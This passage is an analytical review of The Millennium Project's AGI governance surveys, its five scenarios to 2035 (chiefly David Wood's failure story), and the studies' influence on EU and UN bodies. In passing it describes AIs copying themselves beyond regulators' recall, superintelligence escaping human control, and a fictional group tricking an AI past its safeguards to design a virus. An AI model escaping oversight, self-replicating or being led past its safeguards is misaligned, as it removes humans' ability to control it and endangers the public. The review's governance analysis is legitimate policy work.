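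Panellists also saw problems with the multi-stakeholder model. One liked the idea of using narrow AI for governance but wondered who could monitor millions of AGI developments and uses, and compared the job to one person directing all the world's air traffic. Another thought narrow AI might track well-defined indicators but doubted that it could recognise a breach of an ethical principle.

Glenn already preferred this model before anyone voted. In an appendix to the Phase 1 report, The Millennium Project had reprinted his view that a decentralised TransInstitution could be the most effective option, though the hardest to establish. The survey invitation linked to that report, so some panellists, especially the 28 insiders, may have known which model the organisers preferred.

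The ratings for decentralised AGI are hard to interpret. Several participants commented that it would probably happen anyway, but that prediction is little evidence of how well it would work as a form of governance. Decentralised AGI would also be hard to combine with licensing, because there would be no owner to apply for the licence or take responsibility for damage.

Panellists expected disputes over which of the two UN divisions was responsible for a borderline system. One panellist thought the distinction between kinds of AI would become irrelevant once AGI emerged.

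### The panel's own models

The panel answered the open question with more than 30 proposals, which The Millennium Project printed at length because it thought condensing them further would be unfair to them. Many of the proposals borrowed from existing systems.

The pharmaceutical model is the most detailed. A developer would have to study the effects of its technology and report the results before selling it. Licensing agencies would then monitor its use and could revoke the licence if it caused unwanted effects. The rules would also divide responsibility between producer and user, including for harm to other people. This would cover the period after release better than a single safety test. But regulators might be unable to recall an AGI that had copied itself elsewhere, even though they can withdraw a drug from sale.

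Others preferred a certificate, like those of the International Organization for Standardization, that investors and government buyers would demand. It could start without a new UN agency, though it would have little effect on a developer who didn't need outside customers.

One panellist wanted an agency to make decisions by majority vote, without any country having a veto, and wanted rules to expire after a set time. Another wanted the UN to act only where citizens and states couldn't regulate AGI themselves.

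Some panellists rejected the search for a governance model. One expected no workable model until AGI was a mature technology with well-known dangers, and would only track it and attempt certification before then. Another wrote that private competition was better than public regulation, and asked who would regulate the regulators.

### Did the questions shape the answers?

The team listed 28 of the 41 requirements under questions about what a UN AGI agency should include or certify, without first asking whether there should be one. Someone who opposed the agency could rate every item low or skip the questions, and skipping would have made the proposals look more popular. For example, if 50 of 100 people would give an item top marks but 20 sceptics don't answer, the share of respondents giving it top marks rises from 50% to 63%.

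The panel came closest to voting on the agency when it rated the governance models. Two of the models explicitly included a UN agency, and each got high ratings from fewer than half of respondents.

Most requirements also describe a benefit but no drawback. The panel could approve a system "agile enough to anticipate and adapt" to changes in AGI (56%) without considering that companies might find constantly changing rules hard to follow. Taken literally, a complete ban on modifying historical records (66%) would stop an AGI from correcting a mistake in one. It would have been more informative to ask whether people would accept a delay, an expense or a loss of privacy in return for a particular safeguard.

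The meaning of a low rating is unclear in a few cases. Forty-one percent gave the highest rating to allowing self-improvement and self-replication with human supervision. The others may have wanted fewer limits, or they may have wanted to forbid both. One panellist suggested separating the two activities. People who gave a low rating to learning from arms control may have thought the treaties irrelevant, or may have found "learn from" too weak to be a requirement. That item also mentions the verification mechanisms of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system.

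All six questions about requirements covered only nonmilitary AGI. The Millennium Project doesn't explain this in the report, but it may have expected governments to reject any system that let outsiders inspect their weapons programmes. Excluding military AGI leaves a large gap, because it could rewrite itself and escape human control just as commercial AGI could. One panellist saw a contradiction in asking an agency for nonmilitary AGI to prevent an arms race, and another expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research.

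In Phase 1, Geoffrey Hinton wanted something like a Geneva Convention for autonomous soldiers, and Yudong Yang wanted international limits on the use of AGI in military operations. Glenn later acknowledged in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* that national militaries, like companies, face pressure to cut corners to be first.

The panel had no chance to rate a pause in AGI development either, so the Phase 2 ratings can't show whether it would have preferred a pause to governing AGI as it arrives. Jaan Tallinn had raised the idea of a pause in Phase 1, and the retired OECD contributor thought a moratorium of 10 to 20 years might become necessary if nobody could guarantee that superintelligence would stay safe. In a review of Glenn's 2025 book, *Humanity has never faced a greater problem than itself*, David Wood, who helped write the 22 questions, says his main priority has changed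 from governing AGI as it arrives to pausing its development until people can be highly confident that it will be beneficial. He puts the chance that the world will pause at about two thirds, while one online commenter put it at 1%.

Glenn's published replies answer the objection that regulation would be premature and would stifle innovation. In 2023 he argued that international rules would take ten years or more to put in place, so they couldn't block early research. In the 2025 essay he added that nothing was stopping innovation in the meantime, and that if governments moved at their usual pace, AGIs might spread across the internet and make later rules irrelevant.

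This is a fair answer to the worry about innovation, but it exposes a problem with the proposed system. Glenn thought a treaty and a governance system could take ten to twenty years or more, and by 2025 he was citing experts who expected AGI within five years. On those estimates the rules would come too late, so in slides from 2025 he called for national licensing and an international agency within three years. National licences could probably come first, because a parliament can pass a law without waiting for a treaty, but they would not bind developers in other countries.

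## What happens in the five AGI scenarios to 2035?

The five scenarios range from a world where countries cooperate on AGI in time to one where no humans are left. In the bleakest scenario, politicians sign pledges that resemble several of the rules the Phase 2 panel rated, but many of the politicians don't mean it, and the most important developers never join.

### How the scenarios came about

On 26 July 2024, The Millennium Project (2024) announced that it had initial drafts of all five scenarios and wanted them to range "from failure to success". Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn each wrote one.

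The drafts then went to peer review. The Millennium Project still listed them as in review in 2025, and published them on 15 August 2026 as the last part of *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*. It did not announce who the reviewers were or what they changed. No Delphi panel commented on these drafts, although panels had commented on the drafts of the work scenarios.

The Millennium Project sells the finished report, and its free material gives only a title and a phrase for most of the scenarios. For Wood's scenario, there is also a full story that he had already posted on his blog. *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), published on 9 June 2024, describes a failure of AI governance that ends on 1 January 2036. Its first part is headed "Too little, too late", which is also the title of the failure scenario in the 2026 report. Wood didn't present the post as the Millennium Project's scenario,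 but the heading, subject and end date match so well that it is very probably the draft or a closely related text. The published version may have changed during two years of review.

### Four scenarios in outline

The summaries of the other four scenarios come from *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (Di Berardo, 2026). It is an account of a talk that Ibon Zugasti, the Millennium Project's deputy director, gave online to a Russian university's conference in October. Di Berardo doesn't say who wrote which scenario or recount the plots, so only their general direction is clear.

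**Humanity Gets Lucky** is about "proactive international cooperation", although countries that prepare well shouldn't need much luck. Perhaps they cooperate early and something still nearly goes wrong. If so, the story supports cooperation less than its happy ending suggests, because the same policy could have failed with worse luck.

**ASI Awakens** is about decentralised development. Goertzel probably wrote it, since he has long argued for building AGI on open networks and runs one himself. The Millennium Project defines a superintelligence as one that sets its own goals outside human control, so an "awakening" means that people lose control at some point, and whether they come to regret it depends on its goals.

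In **Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister**, institutions change and give AI rights. *Robotto* is Japanese for robot and *-san* is a polite title, so the story is presumably set in Japan. Japan's constitution requires the prime minister to be a member of parliament, so an AI would need the right to stand for election before it could take office. The story would also have to address the problem Goertzel raised in Phase 1, that an AI can copy itself. Voters would need to know which copy they were electing, and whether it would still be the same politician after an update.

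A small Japanese party, Path to Renaissance, has since announced that an AI would replace its founder, who had resigned after poor election results, according to OECD's *Japanese Political Party Appoints AI as Leader* (2025). The AI's main job would be to distribute resources within the party, with a human assistant overseeing this. This role is much more limited than governing a country, and it required no new rights for the AI.

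**UN AGI Governance** describes a multi-level system led by the UN. Glenn is the most likely writer, because he has spent years proposing such a system. In slides from November 2025, he proposed that the UN track AGI research and warn governments early, certify safe systems, agree on a convention and study whether to create an agency. He had estimated that a treaty and a working governance system could take ten to twenty years or more, so negotiators who started in 2024 would have to finish near the low end of that range to be done by 2035.

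After presenting all five scenarios, Zugasti urged policymakers to consider a UN convention, global safety certification and a UN agency for AGI. These match or closely resemble the institutions in the UN scenario. Nobody had rated the five scenarios against one another, so the advice rests on the Millennium Project's own preference.

### The warnings in "Too Little, Too Late"

An AI cut off from the world's networks narrates Wood's story. Its power is running out, and it wants to record how humanity failed. It begins with seven warnings, the last two of which are fictional.

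| Warning | What happens | What people fail to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | A Japanese cult releases poison gas in the Tokyo subway and kills at least 13 people, but can't carry out its larger plans | AI could supply the skills that such a group lacks |
| Election fakes, from 2016 | False stories spread widely, and by 2024 AI can fake convincing audio and video | Voters who think they can spot a fake may be wrong |
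| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korean ransomware hits up to 300,000 computers and behaves in ways its makers didn't intend | Attackers can lose control of their own software |
| Boeing 737 Max, 2018–19 | Flight software reacts to faulty sensors and overrides the pilots, and two crashes kill 346 people | Competition can push companies to skip safety steps |
| Lavender, 2024 | The Israeli military uses AI to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, and seems to give it more autonomy as the war goes on | People take risks with AI in wartime that they would reject in peacetime |
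| Covid-28, 2028 | An anti-technology group tricks an AI into designing a virus, which kills nearly a billion people | Safeguards built into an AI can fail |
| QAnon-29, 2029 | A cult that believes God speaks through its AI almost starts a nuclear war | Another country's hackers may not be there to stop it next time |

Wood sums up the case of the Japanese cult as "Adverse motivation + Technology + Knowledge + Vulnerability = Catastrophe". AI increases both technology and knowledge, so a group that failed in 1995 might succeed later. Multiplying the factors would be more accurate than adding them, because a group with every skill but no wish to kill anyone is not dangerous. It would also show why removing a single factor could be enough to prevent catastrophe, for example by making cities much better at detecting new diseases.

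The real cases are good examples of people losing control of technology, but they are weaker evidence that nobody learns from such failures. Wood doesn't mention that regulators around the world grounded the 737 Max for well over a year after its second crash. It would be more useful to ask why aviation could stop and fix a dangerous system, and whether AI developers could do the same.

### Why nobody acts

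In the story, governance begins to fail when people disagree over which risks matter. World leaders meet at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 to discuss the most advanced AI models, as they did in reality. Critics respond that AI is already discriminating against minorities, taking people's jobs and helping governments spy on them. The UN then holds an enormous assembly called "AI: the people decide" in the spring of 2025. Delegates take turns declaring their support for justice and diversity, leaving little time to discuss the next generation of AI.

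This suits the "accelerationists", who want superintelligence as soon as possible. Some don't think a disaster will happen, some think the benefits justify the risk, and others would accept AI as humanity's successor. They quietly amplify the critics' complaints and borrow tactics from the fossil fuel industry. First they dismiss the danger as science fiction, then they promise that people will solve any problems that arise. Finally they tell worried individuals to stop using AI, which turns a political question into one of personal choice.

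Wood also blames bad definitions. People dismiss accidents because the system involved wasn't "really" AI, or assume that a superintelligence can't have bugs. Separate groups work on the safety of narrow and general AI and fail to cooperate, although even a narrow system can adopt subgoals its makers didn't expect. This is a problem for the Millennium Project, which based its whole study on the distinction between narrow and general AI. It also counts against one of the Phase 2 governance models, a UN agency with a division for each kind.

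Safety advocates win three pledges. Governments agree that AI should never have full control of dangerous weapons, that an independent licensing body should audit advanced systems before release, and that work on a tamper-proof remote off-switch should continue. The last two are close to items the Phase 2 panel rated, and the off-switch was its favourite. But politicians ignore most violations. Secretive developers with far more money than the safety coalition stay outside it, and one of them wins the race to superintelligence.

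This is the most useful part of the story for interpreting the panel's ratings, because it shows that a sensible, popular rule can be signed and still have no effect on the developer it most needs to reach.

Wood is less fair to the critics at Bletchley. The same outside audit could check a system for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, so the two groups have more reason to cooperate than they do in his scenario. He seems to accept this at the end, where he recommends finding ways to include people who avoid discussions of superintelligence.

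### The ending and its weakest step

After the near miss of 2029, the accelerationists go faster so that the "good guys" will have superintelligence first. Then the climate passes a tipping point. Harvests fail, billions of people flee, and governments let AI design ways to cool the planet. These interventions bring relief to some regions but worsen droughts and floods in others.

The regions that are suffering demand a halt, but the others refuse. Someone adapts the Covid-28 virus to kill political leaders in the countries that are continuing. In retaliation, someone else releases malware against enemy infrastructure. The malware disrupts communications, and nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI systems launch by accident.

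The nuclear launch is the least supported step. Wood doesn't explain how the malware causes it or why no human decision was required first, and writes only that no one had foreseen the circumstances. He also doesn't explain why the war leaves no survivors, although a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave many people alive. The narrator admits to reconstructing events from too little data, which works as a literary device but doesn't make the launch more likely.

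Superintelligence also contributes very little to the disaster in this ending. A cult has a test version and a secret developer has won the race to build it, but a virus, malware and badly designed weapons are enough to cause the disaster. Licensing AGI would not have prevented it, though keeping AI out of nuclear launch systems might have. Phase 2 covered only nonmilitary AGI, so the panel rated almost no measures that apply to this scenario.

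The reaction to Covid-28 is hard to believe too. Nearly a billion people die, yet the world fails to pass even the stricter version of the EU's AI Act that already exists on paper, because leaders prefer advisers who flatter them. An earlier version of the story, in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (Wood, 2024), is more believable on this point. There the experts slowly win over some of the autocrats, and a second, incurable virus strikes just as they seem about to make progress. Governments respond, but too slowly, which fits the title much better than stupidity does.

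Wood did not intend the June story as a prediction. He called it "self-unfulfilling", and when a commenter said it was bleak, he replied that the closing sections suggest ways out. In a postscript, aliens revive the narrator and help it send the story back to 2024 with 14 proposals. One is to agree on warning signs in advance and act on them, "rather than letting goalposts move silently". Others are to put more effort into monitoring and control than into making AI more capable, and to use trusted narrow AI to help oversee stronger systems.

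### A strong authority that fails

The earlier article, from February 2024, contains another scenario, "Blindsided", that the Millennium Project might have done well to include. In it, a scientific report on AI risk frightens politicians so badly that they stop sharing information with the public. They create a Global Authority for Frontier AI Models, and only organisations it licenses can get the most powerful chips. The US, China, the EU, India and Brazil join.

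The authority also runs a secret project to build the first AGI itself. Spies who believe that any superintelligence will be kind pass the project's designs to two groups outside the system. These groups skip safety checks and pull ahead. The authority responds by launching nuclear strikes against them and cutting its own safety checks to catch up. The strikes kill hundreds of thousands of people but fail to stop the rival projects, which turn out to be part of a much larger network.

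Each step follows more closely from the last than in the June story. Secrecy gives the spies something to steal, the rivals' progress creates a race, and the race destroys the safety that justified the authority. The weak point is the authority's decision to build an AGI, since a regulator that only restricted chips would have had no designs to steal and would not have been in a race.

### How the five compare

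The first four rows of this table rest on the titles and on Di Berardo's phrases, and the last on Wood's June story.

| Scenario | Who builds AGI | Who governs it | What prevents or causes disaster | Closest Phase 2 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity Gets Lucky | Unclear | Countries that cooperate early | Cooperation and apparently luck | None in particular |
| ASI Awakens | Many independent developers | No central body | Probably the goals of the superintelligence | Decentralised AGI |
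| Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister | Unclear | Reformed institutions that include AI | Probably how well people and AI share power | None |
| UN AGI Governance | Unclear, presumably licensed developers | The UN together with other levels of government | Rules that arrive in time | Several UN agencies, or possibly two UN divisions |
| Too Little, Too Late | Secretive organisations racing one another | A voluntary coalition with little power | Ignored warnings, rivalry and nuclear weapons linked to faulty AI | None |

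The five scenarios in Phase 3 do not correspond one-to-one to the five governance models in Phase 2. The Millennium Project has confused the two by describing the outcome of Phase 3 as "five global governance models of AGI by 2035".

Two of the models seem to have no scenario of their own. One is the multi-stakeholder body, which the panel rated highest and was Glenn's favourite, though it may play some part in the UN scenario. The other is the plan to pool the most powerful chips under international supervision. "Blindsided" comes closest to that plan, and it illustrates one of the panel's objections, that somebody outside the system could still build an unregulated AGI.

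The failure scenario is therefore about too little governance. It probably doesn't explain how a powerful global authority could fail, which worried several Phase 1 contributors.

### The early dates against the record

Only Wood's stories have published dates to check. He wrote the two versions four months apart, and the differences between them are informative.

| Event | February version | June version | By December 2026 |
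|---|---|---|---|
| UN assembly "AI: the people decide" | November 2024 | Spring 2025 | The UN held no such assembly |
| AI fakes help uncaring politicians into power | In most of the world by 2025 | In more and more countries over several years | Nobody has shown an effect on that scale |
| A global authority controls advanced AI | From May 2024 | Not in the story | No such authority exists |
| A cult's AI causes a nuclear crisis | 2025, with a war | 2029, averted at the last minute | No such crisis in 2025 |
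| An engineered virus kills nearly a billion people | 2027 | 2028 | Not yet due |

Wood moved the nuclear crisis back by four years after only four months. The dates mainly make the stories vivid, so a missed date is weak evidence about whether the underlying danger is real.

His account of how institutions get distracted has proved more accurate. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn quotes Bengio as regretting that the panel has no working group on AGI, although one group covers misalignment and related safety problems. Most members worry more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Bengio expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of human control that could result.

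In Wood's story, accelerationists carefully arrange this kind of distraction. Bengio describes more ordinary resistance, some from members with links to industry and some from academics who find the larger risks too hypothetical. Those academics would need better evidence to change their minds, so exposing a hidden campaign wouldn't persuade them.

Other developments point away from Wood's story, in which most people have given up on restraining advanced AI by late 2025. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Glenn discussed progress towards a UN-brokered agreement and "quiet moves" by the US and China towards one of their own (Di Berardo, 2026, *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society*). Such agreements would be closer to "Humanity Gets Lucky", though quiet moves are hard for outsiders to confirm.

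AI has progressed faster than Wood assumed. In the February version, the model that designs the virus in 2027 is still a "pre-AGI". By September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were saying that AGI was here. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the aim of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between steps. If in 2024 the other four writers also expected slower progress, the governments and UN agencies in their scenarios have more time than real ones are likely to get.

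## Did the studies influence any policy body?

Jerome Glenn has taken the Millennium Project's ideas to the European Commission, the UN and Washington. The Commission contracted him to write a paper, and the UNCPGA, the council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, had him chair an expert panel on AGI. But the UN's main decisions on AI came from a separate process that started before his panel did.

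### Four degrees of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from sending a minister a report to changing a law, so it helps to separate four degrees:

- **Received.** Someone at the policy body got the work, for example in a meeting or through a public consultation.
- **Commissioned or cited.** The body asked for the work, or referred to it in a document of its own.
- **Adopted.** A proposal from the work became part of the body's policy.
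- **Decided differently.** Without the work, the body would have made another decision.

A letter or a photograph of a meeting can prove that a policy body received a study, but it is much harder to prove that the study changed its decisions, because the body has usually heard the same idea from several sources. Many people besides Glenn have proposed an international agency for AI, so a government that supports one may never have heard of the Delphi studies. Dates can rule out some claims of influence, since a decision made in 2024 can't have resulted from a report published in 2025.

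Glenn also advises officials in person. A policy body may follow his advice without having seen the panels' ratings, in which case the influence would be more his than the studies'.

### The work study and national governments

According to one claim, government departments in over 50 countries received the results of *Work/Technology 2050*. This is possible because the Millennium Project had more than 50 Nodes, and each Chair could have passed the report to a ministry. But the Project also says that the survey participants lived in "over 50 countries", so someone may have mistaken the number of participants' countries for the number of recipients' countries. A list of the departments and the dates they received the results would settle the question.

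Even if the number is right, it shows only that the results arrived. A national strategy that cited the study would be better evidence of influence, especially if it explained what the government had taken from it. A policy that only resembled one of the 93 actions wouldn't be enough, because some of them had precedents. For example, a country that set up an agency to forecast technology might have got the idea from the study, but it might also have copied the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, which the panellists discussed.

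The work study reached the European Commission and the UN through Glenn's own February 2023 paper on AGI, so its citation does not show that any official chose it. The paper cited the study twice, once for the self-actualization economy and once for the argument that preparing for AGI's effects on jobs could prevent political instability.

A Polish programme planned to use public money to pay experts for a Delphi on skills in 2026. This shows that the programme chose the Delphi method, but not that anyone in Poland used the earlier study's results.

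### A paper for the European Commission

According to The Millennium Project, the European Commission contracted Glenn's February 2023 paper as input to foresight work for the 2025–27 strategic plan of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme.

Much of Glenn's advice was about diplomacy, which a research plan can do little about. He wanted the EU to write its own text for an AGI treaty, start discussions with other international organisations, and talk to Interpol about enforcement. The plan could have adopted his narrower proposals to fund research on the initial conditions that would make AGI beneficial, governance models to enforce those conditions, and ways for auditing firms to inspect an AGI.

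These three subjects are the right test of whether the plan reflects the paper. A general passage about AI would be weak evidence of Glenn's influence, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had already put AI on nearly every government's agenda. The Millennium Project describes the paper only as an input. The contract is evidence that the Commission wanted Glenn's views, but not that the plan followed them.

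Later publicity makes the paper sound more official than it was. Glenn's biography in the UNCPGA panel's report credits him with the EU's "Horizon 2025–27" document on AGI, which a reader could easily mistake for a statement of EU policy.

The paper also came too early to include any results from the AGI study. The Millennium Project reused much of the paper in its questions for Phases 1 and 2, so the Commission's contract may well have influenced the Millennium Project's research more than that research has influenced the Commission's.

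### The Global Digital Compact

Glenn sent the same paper to the UN as a contribution to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments adopted in 2024. He kept the title and the advice to the Commission, including a remark that it "could perform a great service" by addressing his questions. The UN received the submission and posted it on its website.

Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024. In paragraph 56 they committed to creating a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI governance among governments and other interested groups. Slides on *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, trace both ideas to that body. The UN had launched the body in October 2023, and its report came out three days before the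 Compact was adopted.

The paragraph includes no AGI treaty, licences, continuous audits or off-switches. Governments also chose a model that Glenn had considered inadequate. In his paper, he discussed a body like the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, working alongside treaties, but objected that this approach "has not led to a governance system for climate change".

Phase 2 came out in April 2024, while the advisory body was still at work, so its members could have read the results. One member, Jaan Tallinn, had contributed to Phase 1. His involvement in both projects is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because he already knew the subject from years of work on the risks of AI, and the advisory body also consulted more than 2,000 other people.

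### A briefing sheet for Washington

In June 2024, the Millennium Project tried a more direct approach in the US with a briefing sheet, *AGI Background*. The sheet called for a national licensing system in which NIST, the US standards agency, would run simulations to test an AGI's safety before it could get a licence. It also asked for support for a UN resolution under which a group of willing countries would draft a convention on AI, with separate sections for narrow AI and AGI.

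It mainly argued that existing efforts to govern AI did not address AGI. It listed the EU's AI Act, Chinese law, the Bletchley Declaration and a US-led UN resolution, and classified them all as covering only narrow AI. That classification depends heavily on the Millennium Project's definitions, which treat generative AI as narrow. A law on the most capable AI models may still apply to systems that later become AGI, even if the law never uses the term.

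The sheet names no recipient, so it isn't evidence that an official read it.

By May 2026 Glenn had suggested another route. In his slides for the UNCPGA, he proposed that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, form a committee with AGI experts to write a generic licensing law that any country could use. He was still looking for someone to draft such a law, which suggests that nobody in Washington had taken up his 2024 request.

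### How Glenn came to chair a panel on AGI

On 9 September 2024, the Millennium Project and two partner organisations sent an open letter to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the UN General Assembly. *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (Angelica, 2024) reports that 230 people signed it. The signatories warned that humanity could lose control of AGI without national licensing and UN coordination, and asked for a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention.

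Angelica, who advises the Millennium Project, also cited Phase 2. According to the article, the study rated a multi-stakeholder system as the most likely to keep AI in line with human rights and well-being. This overstates a small lead that could be due to chance.

The UNCPGA met in Seoul the following month. Its chairman was Han Seung-soo, a former prime minister of South Korea who had presided over the Assembly in 2001–02. In their Seoul Declaration, the former presidents called for a panel of AGI experts to suggest a framework for the Assembly. Han appointed the panel, and Glenn formed and chaired it.

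The other eight members had varied backgrounds:

| Member | Country | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Renan Araujo | Brazil | Research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Computer scientist and chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| Joon Ho Kwak | South Korea | Technical adviser at the Korean AI Safety Institute |
| Lan Xue | China | Chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance |
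| Stuart Russell | UK and US | Computer scientist at Berkeley |
| Jaan Tallinn | Estonia | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Mariana Todorova | Bulgaria | Chair of the Millennium Project's Bulgarian Node |
| José Jaime Villalobos | Costa Rica | Head of multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute |

The group was well qualified. Xue's membership is notable because some Phase 1 contributors had doubted that China and the US could cooperate on AGI, although he served as an individual and could not commit the Chinese government. Five of the nine members, including Glenn, had taken part in the AGI study, so the group wasn't independent of the earlier studies. Two members had ties to the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund Phase 1.

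The Millennium Project's influence is clearest in the panel's terms of reference, which define AGI in almost the same words as the Project did in 2023, including the ability to edit its own code. They also contain a version of the Phase 2 report's statement that governing AGI could be the hardest management problem humanity has ever faced. Glenn, or somebody working from his texts, probably helped write the terms.

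The terms describe a special session of the Assembly as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global discussion about AGI. The panel's nine experts later made a special session their main recommendation, but they did not arrive at it independently, because it was already in their instructions.

The panel met online from January 2025 and presented an interim report to the former presidents in Bratislava in April. The final report came out on 28 May.

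### What the panel recommended

The report is short, about eight pages without the appendix. All nine members thought that AGI could arrive before 2030. In the Spanish edition, the UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), they warned of six possible outcomes if the Assembly didn't act:

- People lose control of AGI and can't regain it.
- States or terrorists use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction.
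- Attackers use it against power grids, banks and hospitals.
- A few countries or companies gain enormous power.
- AGI acts on goals of its own and threatens human survival.
- Humanity misses the benefits that a well-managed AGI could bring.

The members admitted that nobody could predict AGI's development accurately, so they argued for broad preparations. They wanted to start early because they expected national and international rules to take years to set up.

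They wanted the Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and discuss four proposals there. The table compares these with the nearest items in Phase 2.

| UNCPGA panel's recommendation | Nearest item in Phase 2 | Support in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A special session of the Assembly on AGI | No close match | Not rated |
| A Global AGI Observatory to track research and warn governments early | Monitoring for early signs of superintelligence | 40–60% gave it 9 or 10 |
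| An international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy | Proof that an AGI is aligned with international principles | 50% gave it 9 or 10 |
| A UN framework convention with levels of risk and red lines | Compliance with a possible UN convention | 57% gave it 9 or 10 |
| A feasibility study on a UN agency for AGI | Two governance models that include a UN agency | 47% and 41% rated them high or very high |

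The recommended institutions clearly resemble those in the Phase 2 questionnaire, but it's hard to show that the Delphi panel's ratings influenced the recommendations. The rules that the panel rated highest, about off-switches and AGIs identifying themselves as AI, are not among the recommendations. The experts mostly kept the institutions, which the panel had rated lower. National licensing, which was central to the Phase 2 system, appears only as one example of what a convention might require.

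The experts didn't cite the ratings either, and none of the report's nine numbered footnotes refers to a Millennium Project study. Phases 1 and 2 and *Work/Technology 2050* appear only in Glenn's biography at the end. The footnotes do include a 2024 framework convention proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank where Villalobos is a research associate.

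The similarities probably come from Glenn. He had been writing about an AGI treaty and a UN agency since February 2023, before either phase had results, and he brought these ideas to both the questionnaire and the expert panel. The other panel members may have reached similar conclusions on their own.

The report is also more cautious than Phase 2 about a UN agency. The Delphi questions were mostly about what the agency should do, on the assumption that there would be one, but the experts wanted its feasibility studied first. They expected it to be much harder to design than the International Atomic Energy Agency.

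Their definition of AGI also changed. The body of the report defines it as AI that equals or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, and does not require it to edit its own code. This makes the forecast for 2030 easier to fulfil than under the definition in the terms of reference.

### A warning from the UN?

News reports made the panel's work look like an official UN warning. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* both begin by attributing the warning to the United Nations. Both name the UNCPGA in the next sentence, but a reader who doesn't know what it is would probably assume it can act for the UN.

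The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), made up of the Assembly's current and former presidents, advises and supports the current president. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a post on David Wood's blog, compares it to Britain's House of Lords, whose members are often freer from daily party politics than those in the House of Commons. The comparison is fair on independence, but the House of Lords can amend and delay laws, whereas the UNCPGA has no vote in the Assembly.

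The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former Assembly presidents, did not have observer status at the Assembly when it discussed AGI. Its *Doha Declaration* (2024) included a plan to apply for that status, and its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) still expressed hope of getting it. The Assembly itself can mostly only make recommendations to governments, so a report to the council is several steps away from a binding rule.

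The Bratislava Declaration also shows that AGI was a small part of the meeting. The fourteen former presidents who attended, a record number, wrote at length about Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the choice of the next Secretary-General, and gave AGI one paragraph. They welcomed the interim report, asked the panel to finish its work, and wanted Han to send the result to the Assembly's President "for consideration and further action". They didn't endorse the individual recommendations.

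Slovakia, the host, then had the declaration circulated as an official UN document, A/79/885, which meant member states could read about the panel. This doesn't make it UN policy, because governments can have all kinds of statements circulated this way.

The Millennium Project has added to the confusion. In its announcement, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), it correctly said that the UNCPGA had convened the experts. But four months later, The Millennium Project (2025) introduced Todorova as a member of the "UN High-Level AGI Expert Panel", a name that omits the council of former presidents.

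### The request for a special session

Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session if the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 of 193) asks for one. The President of the General Assembly can help to win governments over but can't call a session alone, so a letter to the President is only a first step.

According to the Millennium Project, the UNCPGA's report went to the President's office by the end of May 2025, and discussions about carrying it out were under way. At a UNCPGA meeting in New York that September, Glenn and Todorova argued for a special session. They also discussed AGI with Annalena Baerbock, the new President of the Assembly. The former presidents adopted another declaration that mentioned AGI.

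The Millennium Project said in *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025) that the Security Council would meet on AI on 24 September and would probably discuss the AGI report. Its summary of the week, published on 30 September, lists several conferences and private meetings but no such discussion, so these sources don't show that the Security Council considered the report.

In March 2026 the Club of Rome, an international group best known for its work on the limits to economic growth, published its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. The 43 signatories asked for a special session, the "immediate distribution" of the UNCPGA report to member states, and a briefing on the report. They include Glenn, Ibon Zugasti and Sirkka Heinonen, all from the Millennium Project's network. The Club had elected Glenn as a member in November 2025.

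When this request was made, ten months after the report had gone to the Assembly's President, the report's supporters evidently thought that the President's office had not yet passed it on to member states. The letter therefore supports a modest reading of the Millennium Project's claims. It isn't independent support for the proposals, since Glenn was promoting the conclusions of a report he had helped to write.

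The Club of Rome's press release, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, described the request as one for an "emergency" session. An emergency session is a separate UN procedure for threats to peace, and the letter contains no request for one.

### Where the UN's decisions came from

In August 2025, three months after the UNCPGA report came out, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which established the 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The timing alone does not show that the report influenced the resolution.

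Both bodies seem to have originated elsewhere, since heads of state had approved them in principle in September 2024, before the UNCPGA called for its expert panel and eight months before that panel reported. The 2025 resolution settled the details. The UNCPGA report describes the scientific panel as one of the main results of the Compact and suggests that an AGI Observatory could support it.

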